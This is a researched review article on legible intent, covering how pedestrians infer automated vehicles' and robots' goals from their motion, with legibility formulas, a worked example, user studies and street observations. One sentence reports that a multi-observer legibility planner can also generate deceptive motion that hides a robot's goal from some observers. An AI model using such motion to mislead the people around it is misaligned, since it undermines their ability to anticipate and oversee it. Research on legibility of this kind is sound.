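# Legible intent: how automated vehicles, robots and other AI agents signal through their actions, and how people read them

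## Reading a machine's intent from its movement

Legible intent is the quality in a machine's behaviour that lets the people around it work out what it is about to do. For example, a driverless car may approach a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, at a spot where people cross without a zebra crossing or traffic light. Before she steps out, she needs to know whether the car has detected her, whether it will stop, and when it is safe to go. With a human driver, she could look for a turned head or a wave. Without one, she can use the car's distance, its speed, whether it is slowing, and its position in the lane. She can also use the setting, such as the width of the road and what other traffic is doing, and perhaps a lamp or screen on the car's body.

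A pedestrian will guess what a vehicle is about to do within a second or two, mostly from its movement. *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer's review of a decade's research, reports that people on the road already judge one another this way. In one study it summarises, Felbel and colleagues used verbal diaries to find out which cues drivers on German motorways rely on in lane changes. Movement made up 42% of the cues, context such as the spacing between vehicles 45%, and explicit cues such as indicators 13%. Because the study covered motorway drivers, and a diary catches only what people can put into words, the figures do not carry over to pedestrians at the kerb. Even so, the drivers relied least on explicit cues, although an indicator's only purpose is to announce a turn or a lane change.

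An automated vehicle (AV) is driven by software. Some AVs have a person at the controls who can take over, and "driverless" here means that nobody is at the controls. A robotaxi is a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers on public roads. An external human-machine interface (eHMI) is a light, display, projection or loudspeaker that an AV uses to communicate with people outside it, in place of a driver's nod or wave. Whether AVs need an eHMI is still disputed.

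### Where driverless cars run

Driverless cars are now an ordinary sight at the kerb in a fair number of American cities. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest paid service in the United States. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). By mid-November it was running driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) gave 13 operating areas in the same week, so the total probably depends on where one draws the boundaries. Waymo's own figure for November was "over half a million trips each week", and FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026* puts the distance at about 6 million driverless miles a week by 24 November,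 up by half since the second quarter.

For now, those miles are on surface streets. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into active construction zones, and Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market that had them. In another incident behind the order, on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol units running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. As Potter describes the footage, an officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. In this case the software had to interpret people's movements, because officers signal a traffic break largely by how they drive, and it did not respond as a driver should.

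Claims Journal (2026) describes several well-funded American rivals to Waymo, and *Waymo Holds Robotaxi Lead As Chinese Rivals Close The Gap Globally* (Scott, 2026) reports growing competition from Chinese companies. Waymo has plans for London and Tokyo. It also plans to launch in Germany, where it would begin with specialist drivers at the wheel of its test AVs, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

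Unlike a passenger in a robotaxi, a pedestrian at the kerb has not chosen to deal with the car. She may be a child, or a visitor from a town that has no such cars, and nobody has taught her how this one behaves. Research on legible intent is an attempt to find out whether strangers can understand a machine within seconds and without training, and what designers can do to make this possible.

### When a manoeuvre is also a message

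The car and the pedestrian are in a space-sharing conflict, which *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) defines as a situation where an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Whether there is a conflict depends on the observer. A driver may see an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who is walking towards the road looking at her phone, while the pedestrian, who has not noticed the car, sees none. The conflict also ends separately for each of them, when that person stops believing that both are heading for the same space. This can happen because someone changes their behaviour or because someone gets better information. Signals are therefore useful even when a car will stop anyway, because they can end the conflict sooner for the pedestrian.

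Earlier writers divided such signals into implicit and explicit ones but didn't agree on what the words meant. Markkula and colleagues based their definitions on two tasks every road user has, moving and perceiving. Through a given behaviour, a road user can accomplish either task, give others information about it, or ask others to do it.

| | Accomplishing it | Signalling it | Requesting it of others |
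|---|---|---|---|
| **Movement** | A car slows down | The slowing shows that the car will give way | A driver's wave invites a pedestrian to go first |
| **Perception** | A driver turns to look at a pedestrian | The turned head shows where the driver is looking | A siren calls for attention |

The table omits one type, the expression of thanks or annoyance. An implicit signal is behaviour that affects the road user's own movement or perception and that others can also interpret as a signal or a request. An explicit signal conveys information or a request without affecting the sender's own movement or perception. Braking for a pedestrian is implicit because it slows the car whether or not anyone is watching. Hand gestures, horns, headlight flashes and eHMIs are explicit.

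Neither definition depends on the road user's intent. Behaviour counts as a signal if an observer can take it as information about future movement, even when nobody intended to give that information. Markkula and colleagues defined signals this way because researchers have no objective way to establish that a road user holds an intention or is aware of conveying one. This makes the scheme easy to extend to machines, since researchers can study how a pedestrian will interpret an automated vehicle's braking without settling whether its software has intentions.

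A driver or a designer can send messages by accident. For example, a car at a junction where a parked van blocks the view may creep forward two metres so that the driver or the sensors can see the cross traffic. A cyclist on the other road sees the car edging into her path and may well conclude that it is about to pull out. The car is both getting a better view and edging into her path, and she has to act on the movement as she sees it.

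When a driver follows a slower car closely, by contrast, the driver is choosing a position on the road, but Markkula and colleagues interpret the main effect as pressure on the car in front to speed up or move over. Their catalogue of behaviour from earlier studies also includes cars that approach a pedestrian without changing their speed or their distance to the side, and lists this as a sign that the car will go first. People can therefore read intent from any way a vehicle moves, and a steady speed is as readable as braking. A planner that treats steady speed as the absence of a signal will misjudge what people outside the car are concluding.

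The same catalogue suggests that explicit signals can also be ambiguous, even though their only purpose is to communicate. Researchers have recorded drivers flashing their headlights to show that they are going first, to show that they are giving way, and to tell a slower vehicle to speed up. Presumably people can tell these meanings apart by how the car is moving at the time.

An AV differs most from a human driver in the lower row of the table. People turn their eyes and head towards what they are looking at, so others can see where they are looking. The sensors on an AV typically do not turn towards anything. Markkula and colleagues conclude that, as long as this holds, an AV's implicit signals can come only from its movement, which has to indicate what the vehicle perceives as well as what it is doing. A pedestrian at the kerb must therefore judge from the car's movement whether it has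 detected her. If the car brakes, she can infer that it has probably detected her and will probably stop. If it holds its speed, she cannot tell whether it has failed to detect her or has detected her and is going first. She has equally good reason to stay on the kerb in either case, but she has reason to wave only if the car has not detected her. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) notes that pedestrians sometimes use gestures and eye contact with AVs to make sure of being seen and to ask for the right of way.

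### From action to goal, and from goal to action

The usual explanation for why slowing down suggests "it is stopping for me" is the principle of rational action, which the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed in the 1990s. According to this principle, people assume that an agent has a goal and acts efficiently, or at least justifiably, to reach it. Someone who walks across an empty square in a wide curve looks a little strange. If there is a large puddle in the middle, the same curve looks sensible, and an onlooker can tell where the walker is going.

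The habit of inferring goals from actions starts early, as infants show when they are surprised by an action that does not fit its apparent goal. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) cites experiments by Kamewari and colleagues showing that the habit extends to non-human agents, including robots. A person can therefore start reading a machine's intent without any theory of how it works, as long as the machine appears to be pursuing a goal.

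The assumption lets people reason from action to goal and from goal to action. Someone who sees a colleague pour beans into a grinder infers that the colleague is making coffee, and someone who already knows that the colleague wants coffee expects the beans to go into the grinder. On Csibra and Gergely's account, observers infer a goal from an action by considering what the agent might be after and asking which of those outcomes the action would bring about most efficiently.

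The pedestrian at the crossing has to judge whether the car will go through first or stop. A car that is going through has no reason to brake, so if it starts to slow well before the crossing, the pedestrian can infer that it will stop. If it has not slowed at that distance, the pedestrian learns little, because keeping its speed is efficient both for a car that is going through and for one that will brake later and stop.

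Dragan and Srinivasa defined a property of motion for each inference. Legibility concerns the inference from action to goal. Motion is legible when someone who has seen only part of it can infer the right goal quickly and confidently. Predictability concerns the inference from goal to action. Motion is predictable when it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Both properties are defined mathematically, using a cost function that represents the observer's idea of efficiency. Predictable motion is also legible when only one goal could explain it, but it may not be when several could. Roboticists had often treated the two properties as one, assuming that a robot that moves as expected must also be easy to understand.

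Handwriting can be predictable without being legible. A person filling in a form for a stranger writes carefully so that the stranger can read it. In a diary, the same person writes out of habit and with as little effort as possible. Friends who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might not be able to read any of it.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's example, a robot's hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together, one green and one red. Anyone who knew that the robot was after the green object would expect the hand to move straight towards it. An onlooker who did not know could not identify the target from the first part of that path, because it could lead to either object. If the hand instead swings out, away from the red object, the path is longer and less expected, but the onlooker can name the target almost at once. Early braking at a crossing works the same way. The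 car loses some time that it would have saved by stopping later, and this reveals its intent, because a car that meant to go through would not have accepted the delay.

In Dragan and Srinivasa's user studies, exaggerating the robot's movement beyond a certain point confused people and made them less sure of what it was doing. They also say that finding out what each observer expects the robot to be efficient at is a key unsolved difficulty. Researchers can ask people this in a laboratory, but observers on a street are strangers, and their expectations most likely come from a lifetime of seeing cars with human drivers.

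Many people will not know that they need other cues, because they will not notice that the car has no driver. In a Wizard-of-Oz study summarised by Lee and Domeyer, Berge and colleagues sent cyclists past a car whose hidden driver made it appear to drive itself. About 30% of the cyclists noticed that the driver was missing, and 98% did when the experimenters prompted them. Most people will therefore read an AV at first as they read any other car. This helps its designers as long as the software brakes, waits and pulls away for the reasons a driver would. If it slows for something that no driver would slow for, a pedestrian at the kerb may take it as an invitation to cross.

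## How legible and predictable motion are defined, computed and tested

To plan for a pedestrian's guess, a machine needs software with an observer model, which describes how a person infers the machine's goal from its actions. Dragan and Srinivasa based theirs on the principle of rational action. Their model calculates how efficiently the movement seen so far serves each possible goal, and treats the goals it serves well as more likely. They developed it for robot arms reaching for objects on a table, and planners published in 2026 still start from their formulas.

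### From expected effort to a probability for each goal

The model begins with a cost function, C, which assigns a number to every possible path. The more efficient a path looks to the observer, the lower its cost. If people expect a robot's hand to go straight to whatever it picks up, path length can serve as the cost. In their examples, Dragan and Srinivasa used half the squared speed, added up over the movement, which also gives a straight line the lowest cost.

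The most predictable path is the cheapest one. A slight curve would hardly astonish an observer who expects a straight line, though, so the model makes costlier paths less probable without ruling them out:

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

The expression exp(−C) is e, about 2.72, raised to the power −C. A path with zero cost scores 1, and each additional unit of cost divides the score by e. Dragan and Srinivasa took this form from the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller chooses the probabilities that assume the least beyond what the modeller knows.

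Legibility depends on the inference from action to goal. Suppose an observer has watched a robot's hand travel from its start, S, to its present position, Q, and wonders which of several goals it is heading for. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the probability of each goal G:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(G) is the prior, the probability that the observer gave to goal G before the hand moved. Without other information, every goal gets the same prior. P(path so far | G) is the probability that a hand on its way to G would have begun with the path seen so far. To calculate it, Dragan and Srinivasa consider every path from S to G and weight each one by exp(−C). They then calculate the share of the total weight that belongs to paths beginning with the stretch the observer has seen.

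Adding up all those paths is rarely feasible, so they let the cheapest path stand in for the whole family. This shortcut, known as Laplace's method, suits cost functions that are roughly quadratic. With V_G(Q) as the cost of the cheapest path from Q to G, the result is:

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. The numerator contains the cost of reaching G by the path already taken, assuming the rest of the trip is as efficient as possible. The denominator contains the cost of the best path from the start to G. A goal is therefore probable when the movement so far has been close to an efficient way of reaching it.

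The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the hand is heading for, so it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. Under the model, the observer's guess therefore depends on where the hand is now and the cost of reaching each goal from there, not on the route the hand took.

A legible path makes the true goal probable early on. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with a weight f(t) that favours the beginning:

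legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice of weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. This gives the first instant the most weight and the last instant none, because the goal is obvious once the hand has arrived. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) uses a weight that falls in the same way for a robot moving through hallways.

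### A worked example

Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and is heading for a goal at (1, 10), while a rival goal lies at (−1, 10). The observer considers both goals equally likely at first, and the cost is the length of the path. Both goals are 10.05 units from the start, so the denominator is the same for both and also cancels. If the robot is d units further from the rival than from the true goal, the true goal therefore has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

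The table compares a robot halfway along the straight path with one that has swung out to (2, 5) and will go straight to its goal from there.

| | Straight path, robot at (0.5, 5) | Bent path, robot at (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance left to the true goal | 5.02 | 5.10 |
| Distance from the robot to the rival | 5.22 | 5.83 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Length of the whole path | 10.05 | 10.48 |
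| Legibility score of the whole path | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Halfway along the straight path, the observer can guess the robot's goal little better than chance, because the robot is also on a good route to the rival goal. The bent path is about 4% longer and raises the probability of the true goal to 0.68. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* that a path can make the true goal more probable by fitting that goal better or by fitting the other goals worse. Here the whole gain comes from fitting the rival goal worse, because the bend leaves the robot slightly further from its own goal than the straight path does, but much further from the rival.

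However, the bent path is less predictable, scoring about 65% as high as the straight path on the exp(−C) measure. The legibility scores in the last row assume constant speed and the weight T − t. They differ by less than the halfway probabilities do because the weight is greatest at the start, when the two paths have hardly separated.

The size of the scene also matters. If everything in the example shrinks to half its size, the same bend gives a probability of only 0.59. Dragan and Srinivasa found a similar effect with their own cost function. A robot that reaches for something close by has to exaggerate more, because switching to the rival goal would still add little to the total cost. It also has to exaggerate more when the goals are closer together.

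### Why exaggeration needs a limit

To find a legible path, Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable one and repeatedly shift its points slightly in whatever direction raises the legibility score fastest. This procedure produces exaggerated motion, which animators have long used to make a character's intentions clear, even though no one programmed it to exaggerate.

Unfortunately, the procedure has no stopping point. In the worked example, moving the bend further to the right always raises the halfway probability. A path through (10, 5) gives 0.86 and is more than twice as long as the straight one, while a path through (100, 5) gives 0.88 and is about twenty times as long. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that, with two goals, the score under their squared-speed cost can also keep rising as the path moves away from the rival goal, however high the path's cost becomes.

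The problem arises because the term for the path so far counts equally against every goal and so cancels out. However long the detour, the modelled observer never doubts that the robot is heading for one of the goals. A real onlooker who saw a robot set off for a point far outside the scene would probably conclude that it was broken or doing something else.

The remedy is to limit the cost of the path, C(path) ≤ β, as Dragan and Srinivasa first proposed in *Generating Legible Motion* (2013). They call the permitted paths a trust region because they trust the observer model only there. In the worked example, a β of 10.5 would permit the bend through (2, 5) and exclude the one through (10, 5). They acknowledge that the limit doesn't fix the fault in the observer model and only keeps the planner away from the paths where the fault matters. They suggest learning β from the people who will watch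 the robot, or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is.

When three goals stand in a row, exaggerating the motion doesn't help to signal the middle one. The most legible path to it is straight, because a swing to either side would suggest a neighbouring goal. People also expect a robot to keep clear of obstacles, so the cost function has to include a penalty for coming close to them. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the legible path still ran much closer to an obstacle than the predictable one did, because the robot had to go that way to get clear of the rival goal.

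Some planners put a price on exaggeration instead of a ceiling. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, did this for robot arms that assist people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object the user wants, and the robot's movement should reveal what it has inferred. Because the robot has to respond to the joystick from moment to moment, the planner cannot score a whole path in advance. It scores each small action by comparing two probabilities:

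legibility(action) = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable goal)

An action that is equally likely under both goals scores zero. The planner multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to a measure of progress towards the goal. Liu and colleagues tested the method with 20 people in a simulation and 15 people using a real robot arm. Users understood what the robot had inferred better than they did with standard assistance, and they put less effort into steering.

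### Tests with people

Dragan and Srinivasa first tested whether legibility and predictability differ for ordinary viewers. They recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used videos of a reach towards one of two neighbouring objects. The mover was a dot, a person whose head was cropped out, or HERB, a two-armed mobile robot. For each mover, they prepared one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

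Participants who knew the goal from the start drew the path they expected, watched a video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the movement matched their expectation. Predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher than legible ones on average. The other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they had identified it. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. Legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable paths 5.73, while someone guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5.

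Both differences were in the direction the model predicted, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in each set of scores. For HERB, the formula gave the legible path 0.67 and the predictable one 0.63, so there was little reason to expect a larger difference. The legible path also helped less when the mover was a person. Viewers usually named the right goal but took longer to commit to an answer. Dragan and Srinivasa suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small oddity makes them hesitate.

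The one clear failure also involved HERB, as viewers did not find its straight reach more expected than its curved one. Some had drawn straight lines beforehand, and others had drawn curves much like the legible path.

A second experiment tested the ceiling on cost. Dragan and Srinivasa computed the most legible path for a moving dot at six values of β, doubling from 10 to 320, and added the most predictable path for comparison. Each participant saw one of the seven, slowed down to last 28 seconds, and the researchers kept 297 responses. This time the choice of path accounted for about 20% of the variation. Every path with β of 20 or more was easier to read than the predictable one, and the best result came at 40. (These values belong to the squared-speed cost and have no connection with the lengths in the worked example.)

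Scores levelled off above a ceiling of 40, although Dragan and Srinivasa had expected them to fall. The individual answers for the largest ceiling showed that people had either stopped the video very early or waited until the end. A measure based on stopping times could not detect confusion in between. They therefore showed 90 more people the first half of a path and asked them to guess the target, rate their confidence, and rate how strongly they believed that the robot was going for neither object. Confidence and accuracy were higher at 40 than at 320 or on the predictable path. People who saw the path for 320 were also much more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object. The evidence for the trust region comes mainly from this follow-up, which tested only a single dot with two possible targets.

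In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) also had people work beside a robot on a shared physical task, instead of only guessing its goal from a video. The study compared legible motion, predictable motion, and motion that only reached its goal without collisions. Teams worked best when the robot moved legibly, next best when it moved predictably, and worst when it did neither. The gap between legible and predictable motion was smaller than the gap between predictable motion and motion that was neither. Much of the benefit of planning for an observer may therefore come from moving as people expect, with exaggeration adding somewhat less.

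### What the observer can see

The formulas so far assume that the observer knows exactly where the robot is. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) models an observer who watches from a particular place. Its planner projects the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer would see, and calculates the cost from that projection.

Allowing for the observer's viewpoint can change the direction in which a robot exaggerates its motion. Suppose two bottles stand side by side in front of a robot and a person watches from the robot's side. The person sees one bottle behind the other, and the robot's hand barely seems to move when it swings to the robot's left or right. But the further bottle appears slightly higher in the person's view, so the planner raises the hand to show that the robot is reaching for that bottle.

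In a test with videos of a simulated robot arm, viewers named the right goal 20% of the time when the planner did not account for their viewpoint and 44% when it did. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that the arm alone may not be able to convey the goal from some angles, and that the robot would also have to move its head and torso.

In an earlier test with a moving dot, even the adapted path confused several participants near the end. The dot had risen to indicate the further goal, and when it came down to reach that goal, they thought it was changing goals.

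Nikolaidis and colleagues also considered a robot that passes behind something. A change of path that nobody can see has no effect on legibility, so the planner sends the robot straight through the hidden stretch and uses the effort this saves to exaggerate the motion more where the observer can see it. In their test, the planner routed a dot past a small window in the hidden area. Viewers did better with this path than with one planned for an observer who sees everything, mainly while the dot was in the hidden area. Once it had come out, the two groups were almost equally accurate and confident. The observer model predicts this, because the route taken to the present position cancels out of its formula.

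One path may have to be legible to several observers who each see a different part of it. Yammanuru and colleagues score legibility separately for each observer, based only on the part they can see, and plan the path using the weighted total. The same method can also produce deceptive motion by hiding the goal from some of the observers.

### Whether observers share one cost function

The viewpoint model accounts for what the observer sees, but it still assumes that everyone has the same idea of efficient movement. HERB's results had already cast doubt on this. To find out why people did not expect the straight reach, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people without technical training how they thought the robot would pick up the bottle, and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was too big to pass the other object without knocking it over, and another thought a robot would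 be more careful than a human. A third expected HERB to move one joint at a time, so that its hand would follow two straight lines meeting at a corner. A fourth imagined a grasp from above, and the fifth expected the robot to push against the other object for support.

Five people are too few to show how expectations vary in the population, but each of these answers implies a different cost function, and most of them depend on a belief about what HERB's body can do. People seem to need some idea of what an agent can do before they can judge what would be efficient for it. They have this for a dot or a human arm, where the straight path matched expectations, but most people lack it for an unfamiliar robot.

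Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) ran a more demanding test of the formulas in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*. Researchers had usually tested a legibility model by generating its best path and comparing it with one other path. Wallkotter and colleagues designed eight movements of a real robot arm by hand, without using any of the models, and filmed them. They showed the films to 640 people, stopping after a quarter, a half and three quarters of the movement, and asked which of three objects the arm was reaching for. Then they checked whether ten published scoring formulas ranked the movements in the same order as people's success rates did.

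Agreement was moderate, with most correlations around 0.5 in size (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Dragan and Srinivasa's formula did about as well as the others. Some formulas had negative correlations because they subtracted points for the length of the movement, while people guessed better the more of the movement they had seen.

The best formula that didn't need live answers from people used the angle between the hand's direction of travel and the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa's calculation uses the hand's position but not its direction. Viewers may well extrapolate from the hand's direction.

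In a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm, how well viewers read the arm's movements depended on their viewing angle, but most of the formulas gave the same score for every angle. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula also rated the straighter of two movements as more legible, whereas people found the other one easier to read. This comparison used only two movements, so it is weaker evidence than the main test. Wallkotter and colleagues did not tune any of the formulas to the task, so some might do better with tuning.

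The strongest evidence against exaggeration as a general way to make motion legible comes from Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*. They asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles. In either the first or last part of the experiment, a watcher sat across the table, and participants had to make their choice as clear as possible to the watcher by movement alone. They hardly exaggerated their paths, except in some cases where one bottle partly blocked the other. Instead, they reached more slowly, taking 750 milliseconds on average rather than 650, and opened their hands to the widest point earlier in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for example by holding the bottle from the top.

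Kebüde and colleagues then built these habits into videos of a simulated robot arm and had 30 people guess its target. The score was the fraction of the video a person watched before guessing correctly, with a wrong guess counting as 1, so lower was better. Movement with no added cues scored 0.533. Exaggeration alone was worse, at 0.629. A slower reach combined with a change of grip scored 0.460, and all four cues together scored best, at 0.444.

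This does not refute the model, because the researchers shaped the exaggerated paths by hand instead of optimising them. The swing was always horizontal, and people saw it on a screen from a single viewpoint with poor depth. Nikolaidis and colleagues' results suggest that such a swing can easily fail. But the experiment does show that designers cannot assume that people will understand an added curve. It also shows that timing and grip carry information that a cost function based only on the hand's path leaves out.

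### Learning what people expect

If no single cost function fits everyone, a robot could learn one from the people around it. Dragan proposed having observers demonstrate the movements they would expect and using software to look for a cost function that explains them. This works for simple movements but becomes intractable for an arm with many joints, so for those arms her method adapts individual demonstrations to new situations instead. She also tried letting people watch the robot to learn what to expect. Familiarity helped with movements that minimised the squared-speed cost but had severe limits, particularly when the robot followed a less natural cost function.

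Viewers' guesses about a motion's goal are easier to collect than demonstrations. In *SLOT-V* (2022), Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano trained a neural network to score how well each point on a path fits each possible goal. The scores for a whole path yield a probability for each goal, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match a set of labels, such as the proportions of viewers who picked each goal. Because the network uses positions relative to the goal, it can handle new layouts and different numbers of objects. The researchers took the labels for their experiments from existing formulas, so they showed that the network can imitate hand-written formulas but did not test how well it learns from people's guesses.

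A robot can also learn to move legibly without a model of the observer. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*, Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) had a humanoid robot learn from joint tasks with thirty people. As Grizou describes the set-up, the robot reached for a coloured button, and the person pressed a button of the same colour as soon as they felt sure which one the robot would choose. The robot received a reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly. Because an early guess saved time, the robot came to move more legibly, although legibility was not an explicit part of the reward. The drawback is that every trial takes up a person's time.

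The latest planners let a designer set how expressive a movement should be. They use diffusion models, which learn from recorded movements how to turn random noise, step by step, into similar ones. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, ranked a varied set of paths by legibility and labelled each from −1 (highly ambiguous) to 1 (highly legible). A designer can then ask for a movement at any point on that scale. The researchers loosely call the middle value, 0, the most predictable, though the middle of a legibility ranking need not be the path that people expect. In simulated reaching tasks, the movements became steadily more legible by the researchers' own formula as the setting rose, and at the top setting the model roughly matched an earlier one that always exaggerates.

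A robot still needs a way to decide how expressive its motion should be in each situation. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that checks whether a rival goal lies within an ellipse around the path to the true goal. If one does, the robot exaggerates its motion, and otherwise it takes the efficient path. The paper's score for the resulting motion combines efficiency with distance from the rival goal, and efficiency counts for more when the goals are far apart. For a mobile robot in ambiguous scenes, the planner scored 0.59, close to the 0.62 of a model that always exaggerates. In clear scenes, where exaggeration only wastes time, the planner scored 0.76 and the always-exaggerating model scored 0.32.

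The planner was also run on a real robot arm, where it took about five seconds to compute a movement, longer than a pedestrian takes to form a guess. Both diffusion studies calculated legibility and did not ask people to name the robot's goal. Wallkotter and colleagues had found that calculated scores agreed only moderately with human guesses.

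## What people read in the movement of a vehicle

Cars, unlike robot arms, are familiar to nearly everyone who encounters them, so researchers can go to a junction and record which cues people already act on.

### How often people use hands, horns and lights

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*, sent observers to six crossing places in Leeds, Munich and Athens, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit. The observers recorded 701 encounters in which a pedestrian and a vehicle reached the same space at about the same time. No driver sounded the horn, and two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers gestured in the 475 cases where the observers had a record of the driver's hands. About 6% of pedestrians gestured.

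How drivers handled the car depended heavily on the place. At a zebra crossing in Munich, where pedestrians have priority, 73% of drivers slowed for the pedestrian and 55% stopped. At the five places where drivers had priority, 20% slowed and 10% stopped. At one of these, a stretch of road in Munich where people crossed illegally, none of the 25 drivers slowed and six sped up.

The researchers also questioned 144 of the pedestrians just after they crossed. In Leeds and Athens, people reported using the vehicle's behaviour, such as its speed and distance, much more than anything the driver did, and about half said they used no information from the driver.

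These counts come from fairly fast roads outside the rush hour. Lee and colleagues expect more gestures on slower streets, at close range, and when both sides have stopped and neither knows who should go. *Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) supports part of this. It examined video of drivers giving way to pedestrians and found gestures more common in ambiguous situations than in regulated ones. Drivers gestured to settle who should go first, and pedestrians gestured to say thank you.

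Gestures can therefore be needed even if drivers rarely use them on average. Human drivers hardly ever wave, so an AV's inability to wave makes little difference in most encounters, though it may matter a good deal in the few where movement has not made clear who goes first.

### Looking at the car and seeing the driver

Pedestrians nearly always look at the traffic before they cross. *Agreeing To Cross* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017) analysed 346 short clips from about 240 hours of video filmed through car windscreens. At crossings without signals, pedestrians looked towards the approaching car in more than 90% of cases. They nodded or gestured with their hands much less often, usually in response to something the driver had done. Most of the clips (276) come from one Ukrainian city, Kremenchuk, but Lee and colleagues found a similar figure, 89%, in their three cities.

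The people who crossed without looking had little reason to look. In more than half of those cases, the car was over ten seconds away or already stopping, and nobody crossed without looking when the car was less than two seconds away.

By looking, a pedestrian gets information and may also show the driver that she wants to cross. Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether the two also make eye contact. Several American and Canadian road authorities advise pedestrians to make eye contact before they cross, and 66% of people surveyed for *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) said they try to.

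AlAdawy and colleagues then tested whether pedestrians can make eye contact with a driver through a windscreen. They photographed a car from 5 to 30 metres away in nine kinds of light and showed the pictures to two groups of 180 people. At 15 metres, viewers said they could not tell where the driver was looking in about nine in ten answers. At 30 metres, more than 90% of people could not tell whether there was a driver. When viewers thought they could see the driver's gaze, they chose the right one of two answers only 60% of the time. The share of people who believed such eye contact was possible fell from 79% before the test to 53% afterwards.

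A car at 20 miles per hour covers the last 30 metres in about 3.3 seconds, less time than pedestrians usually accept for crossing. AlAdawy and colleagues conclude that people must decide from the car's movement and afterwards attribute their decision to eye contact.

The argument is convincing for people who cross well ahead of a car. It is weaker for people who wait until the car has almost stopped, because they decide when it is only a few metres away. At 5 metres, viewers answered that the driver's gaze was visible about 40% of the time. They were also judging photographs on their own screens, which may show less than a person would see in the street.

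Some of the studies that favour eye contact measured how drivers respond to a pedestrian's look, not what the pedestrian can see of the driver. In a field experiment that AlAdawy and colleagues cite, Guéguen and colleagues found that more drivers stopped at a crossing when a pedestrian looked them in the eye than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. Drivers probably see out of a car better than pedestrians see in, so a pedestrian's look can influence a driver even if the pedestrian cannot see the driver looking back.

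### Gaps and time to arrival

Drivers show their intentions partly by going slowly or quickly. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Barry Brown, who leads a research project on the social world of automated vehicles, calls this a fundamental driving skill that computers struggle with. Video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States shows people coordinating through five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Road users combine these to make and accept offers, show that they are in a hurry, and make requests. For example, a driver offers a gap by slowing and leaving space in front of the car, and a pedestrian accepts by stepping into it.

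When a car is not going to stop, a pedestrian mainly has to judge whether the gap in front of it is large enough to cross. Crosato and colleagues report that people who have reached a line between two lanes may accept smaller gaps than people at the kerb. They also report that many models assume people take more risks the longer they wait, whereas more recent studies found that those who wait tend to be more careful. Both could be true, since cautious people turn down more gaps and so make up more of those still waiting.

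A gap in metres is not much use without the car's speed. Time to arrival combines the two:

τ = Z / v

Here Z is the car's distance from the crossing point and v is its speed. A car 40 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) has a time to arrival, or τ (tau), of 2.9 seconds.

People can in principle see this time without knowing the distance or the speed. As a car approaches, it takes up a wider angle in the pedestrian's view. In 1976 the psychologist David Lee showed that dividing this angle by the rate at which it grows gives the time to arrival. A car 1.8 metres wide and 40 metres away fills about 2.6 degrees. At 50 km/h, the angle grows by 0.9 degrees per second, and 2.6 divided by 0.9 is again 2.9 seconds. The car's width cancels out, so the method works as well for a van.

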